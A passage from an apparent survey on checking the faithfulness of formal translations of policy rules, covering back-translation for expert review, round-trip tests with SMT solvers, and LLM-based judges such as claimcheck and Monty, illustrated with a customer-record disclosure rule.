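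In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) found students making this kind of mistake in Electrum, a language that writes temporal operators as English words. In Electrum, "after Red" means that a red light is on in the next state. Some students put "after" between two statements, as in English. Electrum accepted their formulas because it treated a space between two terms as "and", but in one example the result required the light to be on and off at once. Later students used the keyword "next_state" instead, which seems to have helped. These students were writing formulas, but someone reading a formula with "after" could misunderstand it in the same way.

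### Language models

A language model can put almost any formula into fluent English, including formulas that a template cannot handle. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) asked six models to translate 15 software requirements and briefly explain which phrases in each requirement matched which parts of the formula, so that people without training could check the result.

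Such an explanation may fit the requirement better than it fits the formula, because the model has just read the requirement and was trained on many similar ones. Suppose a draft of the example rule permits disclosure only with both consent and a court order. A model might still write "with the customer's consent or a court order", because privacy rules usually work that way. This would hide the error from the person who is supposed to find it, whereas a template would have printed the "and". Models can also add plausible details, as in "The agent must notify the customer in writing within 24 hours", when r4 does not mention writing.

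*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) presents SLEEC-LLM, which uses a language model to explain conflicts between rules. These are the same kind of social, legal and ethical rules for robots that Troquard and colleagues translated into logic. Lawyers, ethicists and other experts write the rules in a controlled language with the pattern "when … then … unless …" and "within" for deadlines. The second sentence of the example would be "when DiscloseRecord then NotifyCustomer within 24 hours". An existing program translates the rules into a formal language for sequences of events, and a model checker searches for a sequence in which the agent cannot obey all of them.

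In one example, a robot that detects a fall must call emergency support within two minutes, but another rule forbids the call if the emergency level is low. The model checker reports the conflict as a list of events: the fall, two readings of the emergency level, and a series of "tocks", each marking a unit of time. SLEEC-LLM gives this list to a language model, along with the rules, their formal translation and a description of the robot. The language model returns the names of the conflicting rules, a scenario in plain English, the type of error and two suggested repairs.

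Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried the tool. Each group had 25 minutes to work on one case with the tool, then 25 minutes to work on the other case without it.

| Case | With SLEEC-LLM | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Care robot | 4 of 4 problems fixed in 12.5 minutes, after 4 attempts | 2 of 4 fixed when time ran out, after 6 attempts |
| Forest-monitoring drone | 4 of 4 problems fixed in 25 minutes, after 6 attempts | 2 of 4 fixed when time ran out, after 8 attempts |

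The time per fixed problem fell by an encouraging 63% with the tool, but there were only two groups. Both used the tool first, so they had more practice but may also have been tired when they worked without it. A problem counted as fixed if the model checker found no conflicts in the rules, and deleting a rule is one of the repairs the tool can suggest. Deleting the ban on calls after minor falls would remove the conflict whether or not the experts still wanted the ban. Participants reported that the tool made them more confident, but the study measured speed and attempts, not whether the model's explanations were correct.

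### Common errors in the example rule

In each row of this table the formal rules do what the first two columns describe, and only the English is at fault.

| Error | Formal version | Back-translation | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception restated as a duty | r2: record, consent ⇒ [P] disclose | "If the customer consents, the agent must disclose the record." | The agent has no choice once the customer consents |
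| Lost priority | r1, r2 and r2 > r1 | "Disclosing a record is forbidden. Disclosing a record with consent is permitted." | Either sentence might prevail |
| Blurred deadline | r4: disclose ⇒ [O] notifyWithin24h | "The agent must promptly notify the customer of any disclosure." | Notice after three days might be acceptable |
| Misleading predicate name | "consent" is true if the customer ticked a box when opening the account | "The agent may disclose the record if the customer has consented." | The customer agreed to this particular disclosure |

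Even though r2 is correct, an expert who reads in the restated exception that the agent must disclose the record will report an error, and an engineer may then change the rule unnecessarily.

Readers easily overlook a lost priority because they fill it in themselves. Most people would read the permission in the second row as an exception to the prohibition. A draft without the line r2 > r1, in which the two rules block each other, would produce the same two sentences, so an expert reading them would approve the faulty draft as readily as the correct one. A template could avoid this by adding "despite the prohibition" only when the formal rules contain the priority.

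### What predicate names suggest

The misleading name is the hardest of these errors to detect because nothing in the formula reveals it. The program treats "consent" only as a label. In the last row of the table, the component that sets it to true or false checks whether the customer ticked a box when opening the account, but the back-translation says "the customer has consented". A privacy expert would normally take this to mean that the customer knew about the disclosure, agreed to it freely and has not withdrawn the agreement, although neither the formula nor the database contains any of this information.

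An expert who approves the example with its names in place is relying heavily on what those names suggest. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) describes a system that turns formulas with placeholder names back into English, with results such as "At all times, if prop_1 holds, then prop_2 must hold", followed by a time limit. With placeholders like these, the first sentence of the example would be "At all times, if prop_1 holds, then prop_2 or prop_3 holds", and nobody could judge whether that is a good privacy rule.

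"Notify" can mislead in the same way. If the predicate becomes true when the company's mail server accepts a message, the log will record that the agent notified the customer even if the message never arrived. In Kasenberg and colleagues' method, the designer supplies an English phrase for each predicate, so a misleading phrase appears in every sentence that uses the predicate.

One remedy is to print what the system checks: "The agent may disclose a record if the customer ticked the consent box when opening the account." Many privacy experts would object to that sentence at once. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) makes a similar point about LIMP, which translates robot instructions into temporal logic and plans from the result. The plan is correct only relative to the translated formula, the objects that its names refer to and the model of the robot's actions. To check whether the plan matches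 the user's intention, someone has to inspect both the translation and the list that links names to objects. For company data, this list also needs updating, because the formula and its usual English rendering stay the same if engineers later take "consent" from a different database field.

### How well people understand formal rules

Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers to translate short temporal formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later gave similar tasks to other groups, some of them with a version of the logic for sequences that end. The shares of wrong answers were:

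| Study and participants | Formula into English | English into formula |
|---|---|---|
| First study, 57 students of applied logic | 23% | 47% |
| First study, 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| First study, 11 students who reasoned aloud | 24% | 47% |
| Later study, 22 students in 2023 | 16% | 21% |
| Later study, 18 students in 2024 | 16% | 25% |
| Later study, 24 researchers and colleagues | 20% | 34% |
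| Later study, 31 beginners with only a textbook | 48% | 66% |
| Later study, 24 beginners after a lecture | 39% | 63% |

The questions varied, so small differences between rows mean little. In every group, people made fewer mistakes when turning formulas into English than when writing formulas. But researchers who knew the logic still misread about one in six formulas, even though the formulas were much shorter than most company policies.

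Two of the common mistakes would matter for norms. In linear temporal logic, "Red until Blue" requires the blue light to come on eventually, but about half of the 57 students, and nine of the eleven who reasoned aloud, showed signs of thinking that it need not. If a company formalises "The agent keeps the record locked until the customer consents" in this way and the customer never consents, an agent that keeps the record locked forever breaks the rule. The other mistake was to read "always" into a formula that lacks it. Without "always", disclose → (consent ∨ order) covers only the first moment of a run, so a reader who supplies the word would approve a prohibition that lapses after one step. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) have since built an automated tutor based on this research, described in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*.

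The experiment in *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) comes closer to the task of approving a rule. Participants saw the starting position of a capture-the-flag game and a set of rules in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical values and time limits. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some of these plans would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. The 62 participants were right 45% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for random guessing among the three answers.

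Participants tended to prefer the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. They also tended to approve the rules, so they were right more often than wrong when the rules were good, but wrong more often than right when the rules allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that some participants stopped looking once they had found a winning plan. Familiarity with formal methods was associated with somewhat higher scores, but the 13 participants who knew the subject well were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

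Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up, also titled *STL*, with 55 people who could answer only "valid" or "invalid". Some participants had to produce example routes before answering, and some of these also learned whether each route obeyed the rules. Those who produced routes took about twice as long as the others but were not significantly more accurate. Overall accuracy was 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. This time accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid rules, so the inclination to approve may depend on the task.

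Hurley and colleagues deliberately left out English versions. They cite earlier experiments, including those in Vinter (1998), *Evaluating formal specifications*, in which English wording led readers to use everyday reasoning where the task required logic. Siu and colleagues describe a related finding from Vinter's work, that trained computer scientists also reasoned less formally when a specification referred to real things. That would make names like "consent" a risk even for readers who know the notation.

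Splitting a formula into levels may make it easier to understand. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people with a technical background, who understood robot tasks faster and more accurately when the formula was split this way. But the analysis excluded people with low scores, so it does not show whether the layout helps those who struggle most.

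### What an approval is worth

An expert who approves a back-translated rule is approving the sentence. That approval covers the formula only if the sentence and the formula mean the same thing, and it covers the agent's behavior only if the predicates are true in the cases the expert has in mind. Engineers can check a template's fixed phrases once and reuse them for every rule, but a language model can make a new error in each sentence it writes.

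Reviewers also miss errors when the sentence describes the formal rule accurately. Suppose that 20 of 100 formal rules are wrong and that reviewers judge correct and wrong rules alike with 65% accuracy, the overall rate in the follow-up experiment. They would approve 52 of the 80 correct rules and 7 of the 20 wrong ones. About 12% of the approved rules would then be wrong, compared with 20% before the review, but they would also have rejected 28 correct rules. Privacy experts reviewing a short rule in their own field may well do better than volunteers predicting the outcome of an unfamiliar game. A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes, and both are likely to miss the ticked box if they both read "the customer has consented".

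Siu and colleagues suggest asking reviewers which of several versions is right, instead of whether a single version is, and showing them example runs next to the rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest that programs could search for borderline cases. One participant in their experiment did something similar without help by imagining a robot trying to lose and checking whether the rules would stop it. A reviewer of the example rule could imagine an agent trying to disclose as many records as possible. The program might then show this case, which a privacy expert can object to without reading any logic: "A customer ticked the consent box in 2021. Today the agent sends her record to an insurer. Permitted."

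## The round trip as a test of faithfulness

A round trip replaces part of a reviewer's reading of a back-translation with a calculation. A translator turns the back-translation into logic again, and a solver checks whether the new formula is equivalent to the original, as it should be if every step preserved the meaning. The test does not require a correct formal version of the policy, which most policies lack.

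### The procedure

In April 2026, Amrollahi and colleagues combined this test with a way to repair the errors it finds:

1. A language model formalises the source text. Call the result the first formula.
2. The model back-translates the first formula into English, without seeing the source text.
3. The model formalises the back-translation, without seeing anything earlier. Call the result the second formula.
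4. An SMT solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false.
5. If there is one, a model acting as judge reads both texts and both formulas, names the earliest step that changed the meaning, and explains the fault.
6. The model redoes that step with the explanation in its prompt, and then redoes every later step. The solver compares the formulas again.

The procedure allows up to three rounds of repair. Every translation and repair is a separate call to the model, and every prompt contains the same schema. If a formula has syntax errors, the model gets up to five attempts to correct them before the formula goes to the solver.

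The judge's explanation must mention only the two versions on either side of the faulty step. When the model redoes a back-translation, for example, the explanation describes how the sentence departs from the first formula but leaves out the source text. If it included details of the source text, the model might write a sentence that matches that text instead of the formula.

The method works for any formal language with a test for equivalence. The defeasible version of the example rule has no such direct test, so the cases below use the propositional version.

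### Two errors in the example rule

Suppose the model correctly formalises the first sentence of the example as disclose → (consent ∨ order), but then translates it back as "If the customer has consented or a court has ordered it, the agent must disclose the record." This turns the exception into a duty, and formalising the new sentence gives (consent ∨ order) → disclose.

The solver returns SAT, perhaps with a situation in which the customer has consented and the agent discloses nothing. The first formula allows this, but the second forbids it. A careful judge finds that the first formula matches the source text, but that the back-translation requires disclosure where the formula only permits it. The model leaves the first formula unchanged and rewrites the back-translation as "The agent may disclose the record only if the customer has consented or a court has ordered it". It then formalises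 that sentence, and the solver returns UNSAT.

If a careless judge faulted the first formula for not requiring disclosure, the model might replace it with (consent ∨ order) → disclose. The later steps would probably reproduce this formula, and the procedure would report success for a rule that forces the agent to hand over records.

In the other case, the model omits the court order and writes disclose → consent. It back-translates this accurately as "The agent must not disclose a customer's record unless the customer has consented." The second formula is again disclose → consent, and the solver returns UNSAT on the first attempt. The judge runs only when the formulas differ, so no model compares this formula with the source text.

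### Results on Texas statutes

Amrollahi and colleagues used 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code, on matters such as overtaking and school buses, and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code, on matters such as licences and protected species. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 each translated both sets. Before any repair, the two formulas were equivalent for 44.7% to 67.1% of the rules.

The experiment compared repairing the diagnosed step with two simpler methods, redoing a random step and starting again from the source text. The table gives the percentage of rules whose formulas were equivalent at the end.

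| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Step diagnosed by the same model | Step diagnosed by Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Diagnosis worked well for Claude and took 7 to 10 model calls per repaired rule, compared with 12 to 20 for the simpler methods. On the wildlife rules, however, its small lead over starting again disappeared in two reruns.

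GPT diagnosed its own errors poorly. It traced the error to the first formalisation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Repairing that step means redoing every step after it, so GPT was effectively starting again, with a diagnosis added to the work. When Claude did the diagnosis and GPT still did all the translation and repair, agreement rose to 90.7% for traffic rules and 94.7% for wildlife rules. The number of calls per repaired wildlife rule fell from 26 to 6.

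Part of the problem was the prompt's instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Without that instruction, the share of GPT's initial diagnoses that placed the fault in the first step fell from 84% to 9% in traffic cases and from 96% to 16% in wildlife cases. This may have been an overcorrection, since Claude, using the ordered prompt on GPT's translations, placed the fault in the first step almost half the time. The paper does not report repairs based on GPT's revised diagnoses.

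Across the four combinations of model and statute, 26 different rules resisted all three repair methods. They had four kinds of difficulty:

- **Missing vocabulary.** The schema lacked a predicate that the rule needed, so the two formalisations used different substitutes.
- **Compound conditions.** The model grouped nested "and" and "or" conditions differently each time.
- **Exceptions that suspend a duty.** The model back-translated the exception as a positive rule and then formalised the opposite of what the text meant, much as in the first case above.
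- **Thresholds that depend on something else.** If the example allowed 24 hours for notice to private customers but 72 for companies, the model might keep one number and drop the dependency.

All four are common in company policies. The experiment also avoided the difficulty of interpreting a rule using definitions and exceptions from other sections of a policy, because it treated each rule as self-contained.

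### Checking the rules that passed

The percentages in the table measure agreement between formulas. To test whether agreement was associated with faithfulness, Amrollahi and colleagues compared each source text with its back-translation, using a small language model trained to classify whether one text implies or contradicts another. They counted a rule as having drifted if the model classified the two texts as contradictory or unrelated. Across all the set-ups with repair, 16.2% of the rules that passed had drifted, compared with 28.7% of those that failed.

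The paper's counts do not suggest that repair produces agreement at the expense of meaning. Of the 258 translations that passed without repair, 39 (15%) had drifted. Repairing the step that the translating model itself diagnosed added another 120 passes, of which 18 (15%) had drifted.

The drift rate is not an error rate for formulas, however. The small model was not trained on legal text, and shared words tend to skew the results of models of its kind. The categories counted as drift also leave out some real errors. A back-translation that omits the court order makes the example rule stricter, so its correct label is "strengthened". The paper does not count this label as drift, because accurate but wordy back-translations often receive it too. Even a perfect classifier would therefore not have counted the missing court order as drift.

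One of the paper's authors checked 25 of Claude's formalisations by hand, without knowing which had passed the round trip. Of the 14 that passed, 1 was not fully faithful, compared with 3 of the 11 that failed. Each of these four had a single detail wrong, such as a bound or a qualifier, and none badly distorted its rule. This difference is in the expected direction, but with so few rules a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The same person marked where each of the 11 failed trips had first lost meaning, and agreed with Claude's diagnosis in 7 cases.

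### What agreement proves

The solver compares the first formula with the result of translating that formula into English and back, not with the source text. A perfect back-translator followed by a perfect formaliser would return every formula unchanged, including the wrong ones. Agreement is therefore direct evidence only about the last two translations. It is indirect evidence about the first only if wrong formulas are less likely than right ones to come back unchanged.

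Suppose that 90 of 100 first formulas are right and that the rest of the trip returns 80% of all formulas intact, whether right or wrong. Then 72 right formulas and 8 wrong ones pass, so 10% of those that pass are wrong, the same share as before the test. If the trip still returns 80% of the right formulas but only 40% of the wrong ones, then 72 right and 4 wrong formulas pass. About 5% of those that pass are wrong, compared with 25% of those that fail. These numbers are invented, but their pattern is close to the one in the check by hand.

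There are two reasons to expect wrong formulas to pass the round trip less often. A rule with nested conditions can cause errors at every step, so if the first formula is wrong, the later steps are more likely to be wrong too. Models also tend to write what rules usually require, so they may back-translate a wrong "and" as "or". This would mislead a human reviewer, but the solver would detect the error because the second formula would contain "or" and differ from the first.

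A more accurate back-translator can make the solver's comparison a weaker test of faithfulness to the source text. If the back-translation used a controlled language such as Attempto, every formula would come back equivalent, so every formalisation would pass the test, however badly it represented the policy.

The source text becomes part of the test only when somebody compares it with the back-translation. Someone who compared the two versions of the example would probably notice that the court order was missing. The next section describes a separate checking tool that Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) build on this comparison in *claimcheck*.

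### Trips that start from a formula

Karia, Bramblett and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Evaluation of LLMs for Truth Maintenance and Reasoning Tasks*, start the round trip with a formula rather than a sentence. Their program generates random formulas from a grammar. A language model describes each formula in English and then, without access to the formula, translates its own description back into logic. A theorem prover or similar tool tests whether the result is equivalent to the original formula. A filter rejects descriptions that copy pieces of the formula, since these would make translating back trivial.

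Here the starting formula cannot be wrong, because it is not a translation of anything. The only question is whether its meaning comes back. A single mistake normally shows up as a difference, so a trip with an error passes only if two mistakes cancel out. Karia and colleagues put the probability of this at

(1 − i) × (1 − f) × h

where i is the chance that the English description is accurate, f is the chance that the model formalises a description accurately, and h is the chance that a wrong formalisation of a wrong description happens to restore the original meaning. If i and f are 0.9 and h is 0.1, the result is 0.001, or one trip in a thousand.

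A trip that starts from text is much more likely to pass with a wrong formula, because one mistake is enough. If each of its three translations is accurate 90% of the time, the chance that the first is wrong and the other two are right is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081, so about 8 trips in 100 would pass this way. Repeating the trip doesn't help, since a model that translates the wrong formula accurately will return it every time.

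The estimate for trips that start from a formula may still be too optimistic. The same model does both translations, so its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose a model wrongly uses "the agent discloses only if the customer consents" to mean that consent always leads to disclosure. If it misreads "only if" in the same way when it formalises the sentence, the trip will return the original formula every time, although anyone else would take the sentence to mean a different rule.

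Karia and colleagues tested 17 models from 2024 and earlier. On logical formulas with more than 20 operators, none returned an equivalent formula more than half the time. The models often misplaced brackets or misread which operator applied first. Newer models may do much better, and the first sentence of the example has only two operators. Either way, the score measures a model's skill at translating and cannot show that a particular formula represents a particular policy, because the test involves no policy.

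### Shared errors

A shared error is a mistake that appears in both formalisations of a round trip. The missing court order is one example, and comparing the two English texts can still reveal it.

Other shared errors arise because the model makes the same mistake twice. Suppose it formalises "within 24 hours" as d < 24 instead of d ≤ 24, where d is the number of hours between disclosure and notice. It may then back-translate the formula as "within 24 hours", because that is the usual phrase, and formalise the phrase as d < 24 again. The two formulas are then identical, and so are the two texts, so neither comparison can find the error.

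Machine translation has a well-known example of the same pattern. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, had a free online service translate the idiom "tit for tat" into Portuguese. It produced "melharuco para o tat", a meaningless word-for-word rendering, which it translated back to "tit for tat". The return step can also restore what the outward step lost. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, give the example of "Kim Jong Un", which becomes "Kim" in the translation and "Kim Jong Un" again on the way back.

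A model that formalises contracts could do something similar. If the first formula requires only "consent" where the source text requires "written consent", the model might put "written" back into the English because the word is common in contracts, and the two texts would match. If the schema has no predicate for written consent, the second formula would omit the word again, and the two formulas would also match.

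Ambiguity produces agreement in the same way. A model that habitually applies the duty to notify to every disclosure will do so in both formalisations. Their agreement shows that the model is consistent, but not that the company meant the duty to be so broad. Using a different model for the second formalisation, or having several models formalise the source text independently, should expose some of these habits, but models with similar training may share them.

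### The effect of a common schema

Both formalisations in a round trip normally use the same schema. Otherwise, the solver would report a difference whenever the two formulas used different names for the same thing.

But the schema can also let a wrong translation pass the round-trip test. Amrollahi and colleagues noticed that back-translations tended to repeat the schema's predicate names verbatim. Suppose the model wrongly uses the predicate "generalConsent" for consent to a particular disclosure, then back-translates it as "the customer has given general consent". The next call finds "generalConsent" in the schema and uses it again. The formulas agree because the English sentence repeated the predicate's name, so their agreement doesn't show that the predicate was right.

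Copying misled researchers in machine translation for years. Older systems left unknown words untranslated, which made the translation worse but the round trip better, because the copied words came back intact. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, measured the effect with such systems on six language pairs. When the systems copied unknown words, round-trip quality correlated negatively with the quality of the outward translation for five of the six pairs. When they dropped those words instead, the correlation was positive for all six. To prevent similar copying, a back-translator of rules could describe what a predicate means instead of repeating its name. That would make the round trip a harder test, but it would also cause more of the faithful formulas to fail.

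Sileno and Marino found signs that a schema can make formal versions more similar while the texts become less similar. They collected 48 simple scenarios involving norms and used two notations, the web standard ODRL and DCPL, which Sileno helped to design. Because they had no dedicated solver for either, they measured similarity instead of testing for equivalence. Four OpenAI models formalised each scenario, translated it back into natural language and formalised it again.

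To compare the original text with the returned one, a program converted each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. The formal versions were files made up of nested entries, and Sileno and Marino compared these in four ways:

- how many entries in one file had a counterpart in the other
- how far matching entries had the same fields
- how far those fields held the same type of data
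- how far they held the same values

The overall score is the product of the four results and equals 1 for identical files. When the prompt contained both the notation's schema and examples, the ODRL files scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on the first three measures combined but only 0.36 to 0.49 overall. The round trip nearly always preserved the files' form but changed their content. Some of those changes may have been harmless, since the score treats a change from "disclose" to "share" like any other change of value.

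The next table shows how the two comparisons changed for GPT-5 mini, relative to a prompt with neither schema nor examples.

| Added to the prompt | DCPL, texts | DCPL, formal versions | ODRL, texts | ODRL, formal versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | −0.04 | +0.30 | −0.20 | +0.41 |
| Examples only | +0.05 | −0.30 | −0.01 | +0.18 |
| Schema and examples | +0.05 | +0.23 | −0.06 | +0.32 |

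For both notations, the schema alone gave the best agreement between formal versions and the worst similarity between texts. Sileno and Marino see a trade-off between formal consistency and closeness to the original scenario. This may be because a schema forces both formalisations into the same fields and loses whatever does not fit. The trade-off is not strict, because the schema and examples together improved both scores for DCPL. The experiments were preliminary, and the results varied widely between scenarios.

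Text similarity is only a rough guide to lost meaning. It can fall because the model chose different words, and it can stay high when the meaning is reversed. Karia and colleagues show the latter with BLEU, an older measure based on shared sequences of words. When "is raining today" at the end of a sentence about the weather is changed to "is not raining today", the score is still 0.74 out of 1. A rule in which "must" has become "must not" could score just as high.

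### False alarms

A faithful first formula fails the test if one of the later translations goes wrong. Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement a necessary but not sufficient condition. It is necessary for the trip as a whole to have preserved the meaning, but not for the first formula to be right. In their manual check, 8 of the 11 formalisations that failed were fully faithful. Claude similarly attributed the failure to one of the later translations in about three quarters of its traffic diagnoses and two thirds of its wildlife diagnoses.

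Somers gives an example from machine translation in which an online service turned "Select this link to look at our home page" into acceptable Italian, and then back into "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page." Anyone who saw only the two English sentences would have assumed the Italian translation was bad.

*Mathesis* (2025), which presents a system for formalising mathematics problems in the proof assistant Lean, compared several automatic checks with human judgements. One check, which back-translated each formal statement and compared the English with the original problem, had a precision of 93% and a recall of 50%. If these figures refer to finding correct formalisations, 93% of the statements the check accepted were correct, but it rejected half of all the correct ones. However, *Mathesis* interprets the low recall as missed inconsistencies, so the figures are not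 certain evidence that the check rejects correct formalisations. A model that saw the problem and the formal statement side by side had a recall of 100% but a precision of only 73%.

The choice of formal language also affects how many trips fail. *ITPEval* (2026) sent theorem statements on round trips through four proof assistants and checked whether the formal statements were well formed. About a third passed at each formalisation step in Rocq and HOL Light, and about 11% in Lean 4. In Isabelle, 4.3% passed at the second formalisation. These figures do not measure faithfulness, but they show that a trip can fail because a model writes a particular formal language badly, regardless of the source text.

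A false alarm wastes time when an expert has to examine a correct rule, and it does more harm if an automatic repair then changes that rule. A cautious procedure would keep the first formula and ask a person before replacing it, but let the model redo the later steps freely.

### Scores for systems and verdicts on rules

Researchers in machine translation first rejected round trips and later used them again for a narrower purpose. Somers compared the BLEU scores of 20 outward translations with those of their round trips and found almost no correlation (−0.04), although the correlation was 0.61 with another measure. He suspected that the low figure was partly due to BLEU, which rewards matching words even in sentences that make no sense.

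Better measures of meaning improved the results, but mainly for averages. Moon and colleagues used round trips to rank 22 English-to-German translation systems. With a measure based on meaning, the round-trip scores had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings of the systems. For single sentences, a similar statistic, also with a maximum of 1, was only 0.19. Some bad translations happen to return the original meaning, and some good ones look bad because of errors in the translation back, but these cases largely average out over thousands of sentences.

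Language models continue this pattern. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, report a correlation of 0.94 between six models' round-trip scores and their user ratings. They also found that leading models, when told to translate faithfully, reproduced awkward phrasing instead of tidying it up. If the same holds for rules, newer models will less often restore a word that the first formula lost, which makes comparing the texts more reliable. They will also less often "correct" a wrong formula when translating it into English, so the solver's comparison will find fewer errors through such corrections.

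A company could therefore use round trips to choose between two models for translating its policies, provided it tests them on many rules. But when a single rule like the example passes, its translation is much less certain to be faithful than a correlation of 0.95 would imply.

People may overlook that difference. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), which deals with operator manuals for farm machinery, describes a study in which 52 people used machine translation into a language they could not read. Seeing a back-translation made them more confident but did not improve their translations. In another study it describes, this one with physicians, back-translation caught a critical error in a high-risk medication instruction more often than an automatic quality score did.

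## Other ways to check a formal rule against its text

The solver in a round trip compares two formulas but never checks them against the source text, so it cannot detect a court order that the first formula left out. The methods in this section add evidence from outside the formula: the source text, further translations, the judgement of subject experts, or sentences that already have correct translations.

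### Blind comparison

The most direct check is to show a language model the rule and the formula together and ask whether they match. Amster and colleagues argue that reading the rule first biases the model toward finding a match. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore splits the task between two models. The first describes the formula in English without seeing the original rule. The second, the judge, compares this description with the original rule, without seeing the formula, and decides whether the two guarantee the same thing.

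Amster and colleagues tested the tool on program contracts and mathematical theorems, not on norms. A contract states what a piece of code guarantees. In one example, the code is supposed to remove the first element of a list, but the contract describes removing the last. A verifier still reports success, because the code does what the contract requires. The describing model wrote that the result contains "all elements except the last one", and the judge caught the mismatch.

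The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of a requirement and a formal version. The formal version is a contract in the language Dafny in 362 pairs and a theorem statement in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq in the other 2,872. Benchmarks of this kind usually consist of correct pairs and copies that the researchers have damaged, so a judge can score well just by recognising which formulas were edited. To prevent this, 1,029 of the pairs, about a third, contain edits that leave the meaning unchanged, and a judge that rejects every odd-looking formula loses points. For example, disclose → (consent ∨ order) might become ¬¬(disclose → (consent ∨ order)).

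The scores below average two percentages, the share of faithful pairs that a method accepts and the share of unfaithful pairs that it rejects.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One call, plain question | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| One call, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

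The middle row is the fairer comparison, because claimcheck's judge gets the same list. Claimcheck scores 4.2 to 6.0 points higher than that row, mostly because it raises fewer false alarms. On Lean, it rejected about 13% of the faithful statements, compared with roughly 30% for the single call, but it missed 11.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 4.1%. A company that plans to enforce its formal rules might prefer the single call here, since rechecking a correct rule does less harm than enforcing a wrong one.

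When Amster and colleagues let the describing model read the requirement, the share of wrong formulas that the tool caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points.

The tool's advantage shrinks as judges get better. Amster and colleagues tried three other judges in a version of the tool that also shows the judge the formula. On Lean, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 55.2 with a single informed call and 82.2 with the tool, while Gemini 3.7 Flash went from 95.6 to 95.2. Gemini's two scores were within a point of each other in all four languages. With the original judge, this version had scored 1.4 to 4.5 points lower than the fully blind one, so Gemini might still gain something from the blind version. In the earlier *Mathesis* comparison, which used the older DeepSeek-V3 on model-written Lean statements, the direct judge did better. A company would have to test both methods on its own rules.

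The benchmark also makes the task easier than it would be for a policy. Plain negations of the right statements make up 92% of the wrong statements in Isabelle and 83% in Rocq, and they are much easier to spot than a dropped deadline. Every pair is short and stands alone, so the scores do not measure whether the judge catches missing priorities or cross-references. The judge cannot find an error that the description does not show, as when d < 24 is described as "within 24 hours".

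### Comparing clause by clause

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives the judge a more specific task. Its system, Monty, translates English statements about Java methods into assertions that a program can run. A language model writes five candidate assertions, and a model then describes each one in English. The judge identifies the clauses in the original and in the description, then checks that every clause of the original appears in the description and that the description contains nothing else. In the example rule, the first check would expose a missing court order, and the second an invented duty to notify the customer "in writing".

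The judge scores each candidate eight times, from −1 for a contradiction to 1 for a perfect match, and Monty discards candidates whose average is below 0.6. One candidate described inserting an element at any position "less than the size" of a list, although the original also allowed the position at the very end. It scored 0.525, below the cutoff. This error resembles writing d < 24 instead of d ≤ 24, so the method can catch such errors when the description is exact enough.

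With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, 75.0% of first drafts on the main dataset were correct, compared with 91.6% of the assertions Monty returned. But the number of correct answers rose only from 312 to 315 out of 416. Monty returned nothing for 72 tasks, so nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from withholding doubtful translations. This is still useful if a person can handle those 72 tasks. On a smaller set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 improved only from 90.6% to 92.6%.

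The score alone is a weak signal. Across all the datasets, a correct candidate outscored a wrong one about 66% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore combine the score with tests of the Java code. If one plausible assertion holds for the code and another fails, Monty finds a case where the two differ and asks the programmer what should happen. For the example rule, an equivalent question would be whether a disclosure with consent but without notice is a breach. Such a question can resolve an ambiguity that no comparison of texts could. However, Liu and colleagues counted only nine such cases in the 416 tasks, and a program that knew the correct assertion answered in place of the programmer.

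### Agreement among several translations

If several models translate a sentence independently and arrive at equivalent formulas, a random slip by one of them is unlikely. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025), in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how AWS uses this idea in Automated Reasoning checks. The system formalises a company's policy once, in advance. When a chatbot later answers a question about the policy, the system checks the answer as follows:

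1. Each of several models, three in the experiments, translates the question and answer into one or more pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C, using the policy's schema.
2. For each pair, a solver counts the translations that imply "if P, then C" without ruling out P. The second condition is necessary because "if P, then C" is trivially true whenever P is false.
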